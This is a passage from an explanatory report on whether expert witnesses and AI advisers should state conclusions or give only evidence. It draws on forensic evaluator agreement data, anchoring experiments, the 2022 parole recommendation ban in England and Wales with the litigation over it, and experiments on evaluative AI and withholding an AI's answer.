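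All three evaluators agreed in 71% of first evaluations of competence, 55% of sanity cases and 53% of release cases. Judges overruled the majority more often on sanity than on competence, and most often on release. When they overruled it on sanity, they usually found the defendant sane, sometimes against all three evaluators. A judge found a defendant insane against the opinion of most of the evaluators in only one of 91 cases. When judges overruled the majority on release, they tended to keep the patient in hospital.

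Judges have long been willing to reject an expert's opinion on sanity. At his murder trial in 1760, Lord Ferrers got a doctor to say that he was insane. Buchanan relates that the House of Lords preferred its own opinion and convicted him.

The Hawaii results suggest that judges do not simply adopt an expert's conclusion. They do not show that judges ignore it, because the experts also disagreed more on the harder questions, which left judges more room to choose. The direction of the overrulings suggests that judges resist an expert's advice most when following it could release a dangerous person. If parole panels behave the same way, Marsh's panel would accept "do not release" more readily than "release", even if the system were equally accurate in both cases.

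In the release cases, disagreement among the evaluators also seems to have carried information about risk. The researchers followed 43 released patients for up to three years. Of the 29 whom all three evaluators had considered ready, 10 (34.5%) went back into hospital, compared with 10 of the 14 (71.4%) over whom the evaluators had disagreed. These groups are small, so the exact rates are uncertain, and a return to hospital is not the same as violence. A single recommendation would have hidden the disagreement from the judge, and so would a list of facts that left out each evaluator's conclusion.

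Part of the disagreement came from Hawaii's legal standard. Evaluators must decide whether the patient can "be safely managed in the community," and the law gives them no further guidance. When the researchers asked 46 certified evaluators to rank 21 factors that might matter, past violence was the only one that more than half endorsed. The evaluators were also split almost evenly on what the standard meant. A judge who adopts an evaluator's conclusion on release therefore also adopts that evaluator's reading of the law, which the report may not state.

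The same problem exists on a smaller scale with competence. In the Indiana court, the share of defendants whom an evaluator considered competent ranged from about 30% to 62.5%, although the differences between evaluators were not statistically significant. The two evaluators in each case agreed 74% of the time. Researchers often correct such figures for the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

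Kappa is 0 when evaluators agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. The Indiana figure was 0.46, a little under halfway from chance to perfect agreement, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement in about 52% of cases. In many cases, then, the judge would have received a different conclusion if the court had sent a different evaluator.

Gowensmith and his co-authors recommend that lawyers and courts pay more attention to an expert's procedures and data than to the final opinion, and ask experts to "show their work". Some reports make this impossible. The researchers cite a 1998 study in which Skeem and Golding found that many competence reports gave little or no rationale for their conclusion. A judge may follow such a report because it offers nothing else to use, rather than out of undue respect for the expert. Removing the conclusion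 would leave the judge with very little.

### Sentencing demands decided by dice

Researchers can't easily tell from court records whether a judge was wrong to follow an expert, because the expert's opinion usually contains some information. They can avoid this problem by giving judges an uninformative number. If the judges' decisions still move towards it, the judges have made a mistake.

*Playing dice with criminal sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006) reports three studies in which experienced legal professionals chose a sentence after encountering a sentencing demand. In the first study, the demand came from an irrelevant source. In the second, the researchers told participants that it had been set at random. In the third, participants produced the number themselves by throwing dice. The sentences moved towards the demand in all three studies, even in the third, where the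 appropriate weight of advice was zero.

The result suggests that telling a panel to treat a displayed score as "only advisory" may not be enough, since participants in the second study were influenced by a number they knew meant nothing. But the experiments concern quantities, such as months in prison, where a judge can move part of the way towards the sentence demanded. A judge can't do that with a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a defendant is competent. The finding therefore applies more easily to Marsh's 18% risk score than to a recommendation to refuse him parole.

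A single set of experiments could also be a fluke or depend on an odd set-up, as in one study where participants got the number through a phone call from a journalist. A 2021 meta-analysis by Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues gives firmer support because it pooled results from many experiments on legal decisions. They found that the strength of anchoring may depend on several factors, which lawmakers could use to limit it and lawyers could use to pitch their demands.

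Palo Alto University's *Anchoring effects might have undesirable consequences* quotes some of researchers' practical conclusions about anchoring. The effect is somewhat weaker in criminal cases than in civil ones, but the pattern is similar. A high demand helps the side that makes it, unless it is absurdly high. A counter-demand from the other side has some effect but does not substantially reduce the influence of the first number, so the side that goes first has an advantage.

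This suggests that showing the opposite recommendation next to a bad one may not correct it. If Marsh's panel sees a high risk estimate and then a low one from his own expert, the second may not cancel the effect of the first. The meta-analysis also found that legal caps on damages act as anchors. A cut-off printed beside a risk score might do the same, even though the panel needs to see it to question the value judgment behind it.

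### Real stakes and real files

Mock jurors and legal professionals in experiments know that their decisions will not send a real defendant to prison. Real stakes might make people examine an expert's conclusion more carefully, or rely on it more so that someone else shares the blame. Engel (2022), in *Judicial Decision-Making*, asks whether effects found in students also appear in judges, who decide on behalf of other people and work under procedural rules meant to protect the decision. The dice experiments answer part of this question because their participants were legal professionals, but they did not test the effect of cross-examination.

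Jurors' deference to experts may also change over time. Doug Green, an American trial consultant who responded to the Hawaii research in The Jury Expert, has run hundreds of mock-jury studies and interviewed jurors after real trials. He recalls that in the 1980s, lawyers in car-design cases relied heavily on an expert's credentials to get jurors to accept the expert's opinion on whether the design was defective. By his account, jurors became more suspicious from the late 1990s, after some experts began charging $500 or more an hour. This is one consultant's impression, but it is a reason not to treat Fulero and Finkel's 1991 mock jurors as a permanent measure of how much people trust experts.

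A stronger test would take real court files, remove the evaluator's conclusion from a random half, and compare the judges' decisions. The researchers would also need to ask the judges what they thought the evaluator had concluded, to distinguish those who had guessed the conclusion from those who decided without it. Federal law is an obstacle to such a test in insanity cases. Buchanan points out that although experts may not give the jury an opinion on insanity, a federal statute requires court-ordered psychiatric reports on that question to include one.

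## The 2022 ban on recommendations in English and Welsh parole reports

In July 2022 the British government told the probation officers, prison staff and psychologists it employed not to say in parole reports whether a prisoner should go free. The ban lasted nearly eight months. It applied to every case in England and Wales at once, so there was no control group, and it did not involve software.

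The Parole Board is an independent body that decides whether certain prisoners can leave prison, including people on indeterminate sentences who have served their minimum term. It can release a prisoner only if it is satisfied that imprisonment is "no longer necessary for the protection of the public". Otherwise, it can recommend a move to an open prison, which has lower security. A decision to release binds the Justice Secretary, who is also a party to the case. His department employs or hires most of the people who write reports for the Board, and he sends it those reports in a dossier. Until July 2022, the Parole Board Rules required the writers to give their views on whether the prisoner was suitable for release.

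*Bailey and Morris v SSJ* (Macur and Chamberlain, 2023), the court case that followed, set out the new rule. Reports had to contain "all relevant information and a factual assessment pertaining to risk" but could not give a view or recommendation on release or on a move to an open prison. A dossier on Daniel Marsh, the invented prisoner, could therefore include his failed drug test, a diagnosis and a risk rating, but not the recommendation "Do not release".

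The rule made an exception for the Justice Secretary, who could present a "single view". The Ministry of Justice's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Parole Board (Amendment) Rules 2022* (2022) said he would do so mainly in cases of murder, rape, terrorism, or causing or allowing a child's death. Officials expected about 150 such views a year.

### What staff could no longer say

The rule mentioned only reports, but the prison and probation service extended the ban to oral hearings in guidance issued that July. It also told staff never to speak against the Justice Secretary's view if he had given one, and listed wording that witnesses "must" avoid because it came too close to a conclusion.

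| What a witness had to avoid saying | What question it answers |
|---|---|
| "I recommend that Case X is released", or that X should or shouldn't be released | Whether to release |
| X needs more time in an open prison before release | Whether to release, and where X should be meanwhile |
| Custody is, or is not, required to protect the public | The legal test for release, almost word for word |
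| The risk is, or is not, manageable in the community | Nearly the same test |
| The current risk management plan is, or is not, sufficient | Whether one particular plan would work |
| The likely outcome if X were released | What would happen after release |
| What would be essential to manage X's risk if the panel chose release or an open prison, and what is available | What support X would need |

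The two judges, Macur and Chamberlain, separated the Board's ultimate issue from intermediate questions, which they called "staging post issues". The ultimate issue is whether to direct release and, if not, whether to recommend an open prison. Some staging post issues are questions of fact, such as whether the prisoner was violent on a particular occasion. Others depend on expert evidence, such as whether he has a personality disorder. Others require professional judgment as well as facts, such as how likely he is to reoffend.

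By that division, the guidance covered much more than the ultimate issue. Whether a risk management plan is good enough is an intermediate question. Listing what Marsh would need on release doesn't imply a view on whether to release him, since a probation officer could say that he would need regular drug tests and still think he should stay in prison.

The guidance went this far because the legal test is about risk. An officer who says that the plan will contain Marsh's risk has nearly recommended his release, just as telling an emergency doctor that a patient has severe blood loss is close to recommending a transfusion. With a test like this, officers can still convey the conclusion in other words if the list of forbidden phrases is short, but a long list takes away evidence that the panel needs.

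Witnesses found the line hard to follow. The service held 22 briefing sessions for 3,926 staff, who kept asking how they should answer particular questions from a panel. The guidance came with answers to common questions, including one from a writer who feared the release of people who would otherwise have stayed in custody. It advised the writer to consider requesting reconsideration if the Board's decision was irrational or procedurally unfair. The judges thought this unsatisfactory because a reconsideration is only a review, not a rehearing. They also said the guidance encouraged "elusive language" and was liable to make witnesses "tie themselves in knots".

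The probation officers' union, Napo (2023), called the change another step towards "de-professionalising" its members' work and complained that nobody had consulted them.

### The reasons for the ban

The Sentencing Academy's *Parole in England and Wales* (2023) traces the wider parole reforms of this period to the Board's initial decision in 2017 to release John Worboys, a serial sex offender. Dominic Raab, who was Justice Secretary in 2022, was also deeply concerned that reports in the case of a prisoner named Tracey Connelly had put forward views in his name that he did not hold, according to Gordon Davison, the senior official who approved the guidance.

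That complaint led to the ban in about two months. In April 2022 officials proposed that Raab should give a single view in high-profile cases. In May they advised him to delete the requirement for report writers to recommend an outcome, without replacing it. Under this advice, staff would have stopped making recommendations in the most serious cases, as Raab had already decided, but could have continued making them in the rest. Raab wanted the rules to prohibit recommendations. On 15 June he decided that the prohibition should cover every case, after asking whether it would look odd to say that writers only present facts but then trust their judgment about less serious offenders. The ban therefore applied to thousands of cases in which he did not intend to give a view himself.

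A ministry official, Stephen Bailey, later gave the court three reasons for the rule. First, each report writer sees only part of the prisoner's risk. Second, reports from the same department could contradict each other or the Justice Secretary, which was awkward if he later asked the Board to reconsider a release his own staff had supported. Third, when writers took opposite sides, the process began to feel adversarial, although it was meant to be an inquiry.

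In July 2022, two letters from senior officials gave clearer responsibility as another reason for the ban. One, to the unions, said that panels would have to ask for the evidence behind a risk assessment because they could no longer "rely" on a recommendation. The other said that recommended outcomes had blurred accountability, which mattered most when someone the Board had released committed a serious offence. The ministry had some grounds for worrying about reliance, since its March 2022 review of parole said that the Board follows report writers' evidence and recommendations in most cases. As with American judges and competence evaluators, the Board could be deferring to the report writers, or both could be reaching the same view from the same file.

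The argument from responsibility is the most useful of the four for designers of advisory systems, because a panel that cannot point to a recommendation has to find its own grounds for a decision. But the ministry did not apply it consistently. Raab told Parliament that his single view would give the Board "a very clear steer", and if a probation officer's recommendation blurs responsibility, a cabinet minister's surely blurs it more. In a May email, Stephen Bailey had described "a real contradiction" between leaving the Board to draw its own conclusions from the facts and sending it a robust ministerial view against release. Macur and Chamberlain published the email with their third judgment in the case.

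Clearer responsibility also protects the adviser. If Marsh's probation officer never says whether he should go free, nobody can later show that the officer was wrong. Martin Jones, then the Parole Board's chief executive, suspected in an internal email of July 2022 that the policy came from Raab's unwillingness to be seen supporting any release. He also pointed out that the ban would silence opposition to release as well as support for it, leaving officials neutral about the "huge number" of prisoners they had previously judged too dangerous to let out.

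### What the High Court held

Adrian Bailey and Perry Morris were serving indeterminate sentences and waiting for parole hearings when the rule changed. They asked the High Court to review it, and on 15 March 2023 the court ruled largely in their favour.

The judges began by interpreting the rule as applying only to the reports that the Justice Secretary must send with the case at the start. The Board could still direct a witness to write a further report with a view on release, or ask for that view at a hearing. A witness who had a view was legally obliged to give it. On this reading, the rule resembles the design in which software states its conclusion only on request.

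The Justice Secretary had the power to make a rule that narrow, but his decision to make it was unlawful because he had no adequate reasons for it and because one of his main purposes was to suppress, or help to suppress, professional opinions that differed from his own. He was a party to the proceedings and was trying to influence the evidence of witnesses he employed, which the judges called improper. The attempt failed because of the way the rule was drafted, but that did not make his decision lawful.

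The ministry did not give adequate reasons because it misunderstood the rule's scope. Nobody there appeared to have considered whether the ban made sense if it applied only to the first set of reports, and most of the ministry's reasons did not fit such a ban. If witnesses can disagree openly at the hearing, leaving their disagreement out of the dossier does not prevent contradictions or make the process feel less like a contest.

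The ruling does not make every limit on recommendations unlawful. The judges accepted that the Justice Secretary might have found adequate reasons for the narrow rule if he had understood it, although he would have had to weigh them against the Board's warnings about delay. But they said he had no power to make a rule stopping witnesses from giving a view when the Board asked for one, because such a rule would interfere with the Board's right, as a court, to decide what evidence it needs.

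Witnesses do not have to invent an opinion either. A psychologist may be able to say whether a prisoner has a personality disorder without knowing enough about his risk of violence to judge whether he should be released, and can then properly decline to answer. A probation officer who has worked with the prisoner for years and read everyone else's reports will probably have a view, and must give it if the Board asks. The judges quoted with approval Wigmore's attack on the old ultimate issue rule, but added that the Board must scrupulously avoid delegating its decision to a witness.

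Both versions of the ministry's guidance were unlawful too, because they led staff to withhold views they had a duty to give. In October 2022, the ministry had replaced the July version with a softer one, which told witnesses to comply with any "lawful requirement" from a panel. The judges thought a probation officer would take this to mean that a request for a view on release was not lawful. According to Davison's witness statement, when a ministry lawyer asked why the guidance could not simply say that witnesses were free to answer, a barrister replied that the ministry had refused to say so because it would undermine the policy.

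Davison apologised to the court and said the policy "simply could not extend to the limits of its logic". The ban achieved little if staff left their conclusions out of the reports and then gave them at the hearing, so officials kept trying to extend the ban to hearings, where they had no power to impose it.

The High Court (2023) declared that the decision to introduce the rule and both sets of guidance were unlawful. Its order records that the Justice Secretary did not ask it for permission to appeal. *The Parole Board (Amendment) Rules 2023* took effect on 3 April 2023. Under these rules, report writers "may" give a professional opinion on whether the prisoner can safely live in the community or move to an open prison, if they feel able to. They should base it on their own area of competence and their dealings with the prisoner. The rules did not restore the old duty to give a view in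 every case, and the Justice Secretary can still present an "overarching view".

### One decision made under the ban

A Parole Board panel decided the case of a prisoner named Chiswick on 13 March 2023, two days before the High Court's ruling, and he challenged the decision. No5 Chambers, whose barrister Philip Rule represented him, describes the 2024 judgment as the first to consider the ban's effect on a completed hearing.

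Mr Justice Fordham held that the unlawful ban had been relevant to the panel's decision-making and had made the procedure unfair, and Chiswick won. The Justice Secretary had argued that the panel must have decided that the witnesses' views on release did not matter. Fordham found no evidence that it had. The panel had gone ahead with its own risk assessment without those views.

Professional witnesses had also moved towards supporting release since earlier in the case, subject to what another witness thought. The panel gave significant weight to the evidence these professionals were allowed to present, but never learned what they now concluded from it. If the panel guessed at the missing conclusion, as Fulero and Finkel's mock jurors may have done, it might have assumed the witnesses' earlier one, because nothing in the file showed that they had changed their minds.

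According to No5 Chambers, Fordham found that the hearing, the deliberation and the reasoning would have been different if the witnesses had been free to make recommendations. That does not mean the panel would have released Chiswick. His case is also weak evidence of how often the ban mattered, because it reached court partly thanks to unusual evidence. The ministry had asked the witnesses afterwards what they would have said, and Chiswick's lawyers had to press for the answers. Fordham held that the Justice Secretary had breached his duty of candour to the court.

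### Whether the ban changed the Board's decisions

In September 2022 the Parole Board told the High Court that it expected panels to send a substantially larger proportion of cases to an oral hearing if witnesses could not give recommendations, which would cause delays and cost money. It said panels might also release fewer people. The law requires the Board to keep a prisoner in prison unless it is satisfied that confinement is no longer necessary, so a lack of useful evidence tends to count against the prisoner.

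Jones had warned in July of the opposite error, that the Board might release people it would previously have kept in prison. Both errors could happen at once, since a panel might refuse a safe prisoner whom a probation officer would have supported and release an unsafe one whom an officer would have warned against. The judges also thought the guidance may well have produced mistakes in both directions. If so, the total number of releases could stay the same while many individual decisions changed.

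The judgment gives case counts for two periods during the ban. Between 21 July and 4 October 2022, the Board decided 3,933 cases on the papers and sent 912 (18.8%) to an oral hearing. From 5 October to the end of February 2023, it decided 5,777 on the papers and sent 1,432 (19.9%) to a hearing. The judges gave no figures for the months before the ban, so these counts cannot show whether hearings became more common. The Board decided about four in five cases without a hearing, so nobody could question the witnesses in person, and a panel that wanted a view on release would have had to order another report.

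Annual release totals cannot show whether the Board released fewer people because of the ban. The ban was in force for only about two-thirds of the year from April 2022 to March 2023. During those months the Board decided some cases using older reports that still contained recommendations, and after the ban ended it may have decided some using reports written under it. The Board also handles both life-sentence prisoners and people recalled to prison from fixed-term sentences, and a change in that mix could change the overall release rate even if panels treated each type of case as before.

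Several other changes came in at nearly the same time. On 6 June 2022 the government introduced a new test for moving prisoners on indeterminate sentences to open prisons. The Prison Reform Trust's *Parole chief warns fewer prisoners are getting tested under new open prison rules* reported Jones's concern about its effect. A prisoner who never reaches an open prison has less chance to show that he can be trusted outside, so the new test could have reduced releases for some time. The Trust also reported that the Justice Secretary wanted the Board to be more "precautionary", which might have affected panels whatever the reports contained.

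The rules that introduced the ban also changed how the Board handles hearings. Before July 2022, a panel that had ordered an oral hearing could cancel it and decide on the papers only if new evidence emerged. Afterwards it could do so whenever the interests of justice allowed. This change would tend to reduce the number of hearings, while the Board expected the ban to increase it. Later figures will also be hard to interpret, because rules in force since 16 December 2025 restrict oral hearings for some recalled prisoners, as No5 Chambers' *The Parole Board new powers and new challenges* (2025) explains.

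The Ministry of Justice said in its 2022 memorandum that it could not quantify the impact of the change to recommendations, and it did not include a statutory review clause in the rules. Its guidance barred recommendations in new reports from 14 July 2022, but a report submitted the day before could include one. Some prisoners whose cases the Board decided on the papers that autumn would therefore have had recommendations in their files and others would not, although all of them faced the same open-prison test, procedural rules and political pressure. A researcher could still compare the two groups' outcomes, which would come much closer to isolating the effect of the ban than the annual totals can. The researcher would first have to check that the groups were alike, because staff may have hurried some reports in before the deadline.

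## Laboratory experiments that withhold or delay the AI's answer

Too much else changed during the parole ban for us to tell how decisions differ when an adviser stops stating a conclusion. In a laboratory, researchers can choose cases whose correct answers they know, give the same cases to two groups, and show the AI's answer to only one group. But most participants in these experiments are lay people from online panels, who judge things such as house prices and lose at most a small bonus if they are wrong.

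### Evaluative AI step by step

Tim Miller's *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* introduces evaluative AI by describing two imaginary friends. Bluster always tells people what to decide, even when unsure, and then gives reasons. Prudence asks what they propose, offers evidence for and against it, and does the same for any alternative they suggest. In a survey during a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster.

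Most advisory software works like Bluster. Miller's example of software that works like Prudence helps a doctor to diagnose a mark on a patient's skin:

1. The system narrows the options. Out of seven possible diagnoses it highlights three, including melanoma and another skin cancer called basal cell carcinoma. It may leave out their probabilities, so that the doctor does not fix on the likeliest.
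2. The doctor picks a hypothesis to examine, such as basal cell carcinoma.
3. The system lists the evidence on both sides. The mark's colour, its scarring, its position on the back and its occasional bleeding support this diagnosis. Its asymmetric shape, its itchiness and a recent change of colour count against it.
4. The doctor examines other hypotheses in the same way, or compares two of them directly.
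5. The doctor decides.

An ordinary explanation of an AI recommendation gives reasons for the recommended option and against the others. Evaluative AI gives reasons for and against every option, however unlikely. Miller supports this approach with Rudolph's 2003 study of trainee anaesthetists. Trainees who fixed on one idea did badly, but those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. The best trainees jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it.

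A member of the panel considering Daniel Marsh, the invented prisoner, might propose that he would stay off drugs if he lived with his sister. The system would list his drug programme as evidence for this and his failed test as evidence against it. It would help less with the value judgment involved in deciding whether to release him. Miller concedes that evaluative AI does not help people work out how much each outcome matters to those it affects.

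He recommends the method only for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where a person is accountable and has time to explore the options. A parole hearing fits that description much better than an emergency transfusion does. He also admits that people who ignore recommendations may ignore evidence too, and that the method will probably take more effort to use.

Narrowing the options already amounts to a partial verdict, because the system has in effect rejected four diagnoses. Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026) go further in a later proposal, *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, in which the system ranks the hypotheses by the strength of the evidence. In their medical example, antivirals and antibiotics tie at 0.40 and a bronchodilator, a drug that opens the airways, scores 0.31. They regard the ranking as the system's "preferences", not as a decision. Because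 the top two tie, the doctor still has to choose. But a parole panel has only two main options, and a system that ranked refusal above release would have made a recommendation.

### When a stated answer raises accuracy

Suppose a person would be right 75% of the time without seeing the AI's answer, and the AI is right 85% of the time. Showing the answer can help when the person is wrong and the AI is right, and it can do harm when the person is right and the AI is wrong. The result depends on how often the person switches in each situation:

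- *s* is the share of cases with a wrong person and a right AI in which the person switches to the AI's answer.
- *w* is the share of cases with a right person and a wrong AI in which the person switches to the AI's answer.

accuracy with the answer shown = accuracy without it + s × P(human wrong, AI right) − w × P(human right, AI wrong)

Showing the answer therefore raises accuracy when s × P(human wrong, AI right) is greater than w × P(human right, AI wrong).

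If the person and the AI err independently, the person is wrong and the AI right in 25% × 85% = 21.25% of cases, and the reverse is true in 75% × 15% = 11.25%. With s = 0.6 and w = 0.4, the person corrects 12.75 mistakes in every 100 cases and makes 4.5 new ones. Accuracy rises from 75% to 83.25%, still slightly below the 85% the AI would score alone.

Now suppose the AI is right only 70% of the time and the person switches equally often in both situations, with s and w both 0.6. The person corrects 10.5 mistakes in every 100 cases but makes 13.5 new ones, so accuracy falls to 72%.

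When s and w are equal, the person cannot tell good advice from bad. The change in accuracy is then s multiplied by the AI's accuracy minus the person's, however much their errors overlap. Here that is 0.6 × (70% − 75%), a loss of three percentage points. People who are better at spotting the AI's mistakes can still gain from an AI that is less accurate than they are. With s = 0.6 and w = 0.4, the 70% AI would raise their accuracy from 75% to 76.5%.

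These figures assume, for simplicity, that the person and the AI make errors independently. Cases that are hard for people are often hard for an AI too, so the AI has fewer of the person's mistakes to correct. If this overlap lowered both the 21.25% and the 11.25% by five percentage points, the person in the first example would reach 82.25% instead of 83.25%.

To judge evidence-only output, we have to compare the person's accuracy with the AI's answer to their accuracy with the evidence alone. If the evidence raised the person's accuracy from 75% to 80%, the 85% AI's answer would add 5.4 points instead of 8.25. The gain would probably be smaller still, because someone who has read the AI's evidence is likely to share some of its errors. The formula also weights all mistakes equally, whereas Marsh's panel might think it worse to release a dangerous man than to detain a safe one, or the reverse.

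Researchers can estimate s and w by asking participants for an answer before showing them the AI's. In the face-matching experiment described earlier, for example, s was about 0.59. But answering first may change how people treat the advice, so *ChatBench* (2025), an experiment with chatbots, had some participants answer alone first and let others go straight to the AI. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes checking whether people with the AI do better than people alone, without estimating s and w. That gives the overall effect but doesn't show which errors produced it.

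### Hidden and delayed answers before 2023

Researchers were already separating an AI's answer from its reasons before Miller proposed evaluative AI. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) summarises several of these studies. In 2019 Lai and Tan asked people to classify texts and highlighted the words that mattered to an AI's classification. The highlights alone slightly improved people's performance, and people did best when they also saw the AI's answer, which was right 87% of the time. In 2020 Carton and colleagues used an AI that was worse than people at the task, and found no benefit from explanations, answers or both together.

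Both results fit the condition above, since a more accurate AI can correct more of people's mistakes and causes fewer new ones. In another experiment from 2020, however, Lai and colleagues found that explanations helped on their own and that adding the AI's answer brought no further benefit. A stated answer may be redundant once people have had good enough help with the evidence.

Other researchers delayed the answer instead of hiding it. This design, called cognitive forcing, makes people think before they see the advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues tested versions in which people gave their own answer first or saw the AI's answer only on request. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) describes another version, which made people wait 30 seconds for the answer. According to Miller's account of the results, cognitive forcing slightly reduced over-reliance,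 mainly by helping people disregard wrong suggestions. It made no statistically significant difference to their overall performance, and participants liked these designs least.

A delay can reduce over-reliance without improving accuracy, because it may also make people less willing to accept good advice. If a person and an AI are equally accurate, there are as many cases where only the AI is right as cases where only the person is right. A delay that made people 20 percentage points less likely to switch to the AI's answer in both kinds of case would then prevent as many good switches as bad ones. In this case, a delay improves accuracy only if it makes people better at telling good advice from bad.

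The form of cognitive forcing also affects over-reliance. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested several versions on people checking AI-written plans and drafts, some of which contained errors. Only some differences in over-reliance between the versions were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Gajos and Mamykina (2022) gave people an explanation but not the recommendation behind it. Kornowicz reports that these people made better decisions and learned more. Learning would strengthen the case for withholding answers, because someone who makes the same kind of decision for years could become more accurate without help. Parole board members would probably learn less, because they get little feedback on their refusals.

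A system can also show its answer only in some cases. In a 2023 experiment by Ma and colleagues, which Kornowicz also describes, participants always saw the explanation but saw the recommendation only when the AI was more likely to be correct about that case. Participants thought more independently and relied less on wrong advice. This amounts to applying the accuracy condition case by case, but it requires estimating when the AI is likely to be right.

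### Two tests of evaluative AI

Le and colleagues built a version of Miller's proposal and tested it on 302 people in the United States, Britain and Australia. Participants judged whether the price of each of 12 houses was low, medium or high. Everyone saw six facts about the house, such as its age and location. One group also saw the AI's answer and the evidence about it. Another saw the same evidence without the answer. A third, the evaluative AI group, saw the evidence for and against all three prices but no answer.

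The researchers measured each piece of evidence by the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, which is positive for evidence that supports a price and negative for evidence against it. If the pieces of evidence are independent and the three prices start out equally likely, the price with the highest total is the AI's answer. A participant who added up the numbers could therefore have worked out the answer the display was supposed to withhold.

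The AI was wrong about half of the houses by design, and participants did not know this.

| | Answer and its evidence | That evidence, answer hidden | Evidence on all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the AI's answer when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Differed from the AI when it was right | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Average time | 17.9 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 18.1 minutes |

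The Brier score measures both accuracy and confidence, and lower scores are better. It is the average squared difference between people's confidence in their answers, from 0 to 1, and the result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A person who is 80% confident scores 0.04 when right and 0.64 when wrong. The evaluative AI group scored significantly better than either of the other groups and took no longer. But someone who put 50% confidence in every answer would have scored 0.25, better than the average in all three groups.

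The evaluative AI group did best partly because the AI was wrong half the time. Compared with people who saw the recommendation, this group chose the AI's answer 20.6 percentage points less often when it was wrong and 6.6 points less often when it was right. If everyone who avoided a wrong AI answer found the right one, and people behaved the same way with a better AI, stating the answer would produce more correct decisions than withholding it once the AI was right more than about 76% of the time. The true figure could be quite different, since people might trust a more reliable system more.

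Hiding the AI's answer and showing only its evidence worked badly. In a separate experiment, 95 people explained their choices in writing, and those who saw only the evidence often ignored it because they could not tell which price it supported. Le and colleagues suggest that Gajos and Mamykina got better results because they used explanations that pointed more directly to the solution.

The written explanations also showed what the researchers call "deceptive evidence". For one house, all the evidence supported a medium price and there was strong evidence against a high one. The price was high, but all the participants chose medium. Withholding a wrong conclusion does not protect people from the evidence that led to it, particularly when the same model produced both.

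Kornowicz got less encouraging results from 375 people in Germany. Each participant saw 20 facts, such as age and education, about each of four individuals and estimated the probability that the person's income was above the median. The AI was right about 15 of the 20 individuals in the experiment. People in the evaluative AI group had to click one button to see the evidence for a high income and another to see the evidence against it.

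| What people saw | Brier score | Average time per person judged |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.200 | 41 seconds |
| Recommendation only | 0.173 | 41 seconds |
| All the evidence, no recommendation | 0.185 | 56 seconds |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 seconds |
| Evidence on request, no recommendation (evaluative AI) | 0.230 | 52 seconds |

Brier scores did not differ significantly between the groups, so the evaluative AI group may have come last by chance. Kornowicz chose the sample size to detect a medium-sized effect, so the experiment could have missed a smaller one. Still, nothing in these results suggests that withholding the recommendation helped, and all three groups with access to evidence took significantly longer than people who saw only a recommendation.

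Only 57 of the 91 people in the evaluative AI group looked at both sides for all four individuals. They also seem to have relied on the system for some of their reasoning. When Kornowicz asked participants how they had decided, those without AI mentioned 3.1 of the individuals' characteristics on average, compared with 1.6 in the evaluative AI group. Some people in the latter group may have described the AI's evidence instead of listing the facts behind it. But if people can rely on a list of pros and cons instead of reasoning for themselves, removing the recommendation will not by itself make them judge independently.

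Several differences between the two experiments could explain the conflicting results. Kornowicz's AI was more accurate than Le and colleagues', which made its answer more useful, although it was not much better than the participants. His evaluative AI group had to ask for evidence that Le and colleagues displayed automatically. He also offered a bonus of up to £6 for only four judgments, to imitate the infrequent, higher-stakes decisions that Miller had in mind. Both experiments used lay people, whereas Miller's proposal relies on the expertise that a doctor or parole panel brings to the evidence.

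Accuracy may also be too narrow a test. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* found that recommendations led people to decide on less evidence without making them less accurate overall. In the study, 290 people in Britain judged whether a theme was present and picked out supporting words. The researchers measured how well people could tell when the theme was present separately from how readily they said it was. Two parole panels could each make ten mistakes, one by detaining ten safe prisoners and the other by releasing ten dangerous ones. Their accuracy would be identical, but the prisoners and the public would not regard them as equivalent.

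### Experiments with language models

In these two experiments, simple statistical models supplied the evidence, mostly as numbers and bar charts. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, are better suited to Prudence's role because they can write arguments about a case in ordinary prose and respond to a person's reasoning.

Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, tested whether AI can help people report illegal social media posts by giving arguments for and against several legal provisions without selecting one. The 450 participants, all in Germany, went through a feed of 12 posts, two of them illegal, and had to choose the provision of German criminal law that each illegal post broke. A third of them worked unaided, a third saw one suggested provision with a short rationale, and a third saw the arguments with no provision selected.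 For everyone with AI help, the AI was right about one illegal post and wrong about the other.

When the AI was wrong, 74.0% of the people who saw arguments on both sides chose the correct provision, compared with 46.0% of those who saw a recommendation. When the AI was right, the recommendation group did slightly better, at 86.7% against 82.0%. That difference was not statistically significant, but the experiment does not rule out a real loss in accuracy. The recommendation group was also faster in these cases, taking a median of about 204 seconds against 236.

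Taken at face value, these figures imply a break-even point at an AI accuracy of about 86%. Above that, the 4.7 points lost when the AI is right outweigh the 28 points gained when it is wrong. The estimate is very sensitive to the 4.7-point loss. If the true loss were 10 points, the break-even point would fall to 74%. If there were no loss, the arguments would do at least as well as a recommendation at any level of AI accuracy.

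The benefit also depended on the kind of mistake, and was largest when the AI favoured a provision close to the correct one. When the AI favoured an irrelevant provision, people given a recommendation often noticed the error themselves, so the other design had fewer errors to prevent. This matters for parole and medicine, where dangerous mistakes are likely to be plausible.

When the AI was wrong, the researchers gave the wrong provision stronger supporting arguments and played down its rivals. Most people still chose correctly, unlike Le and colleagues' participants with the deceptive house. This may be because people could check the arguments against the text of the post, whereas a list of a house's features doesn't show its true price.

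Choosing better did not lead people to write better reasons. Two coders rated participants' explanations for their reports and found no reliable difference between the three groups in depth, coverage of the legal elements or overall quality. A court or parole board that withholds recommendations to improve its reasoning may therefore not get better written reasons. Sekwenz and colleagues point out that their form already required everyone to identify legal elements and evidence, which may have raised the quality of all the explanations. If so, a good form may improve written reasons more than limiting what the AI says.

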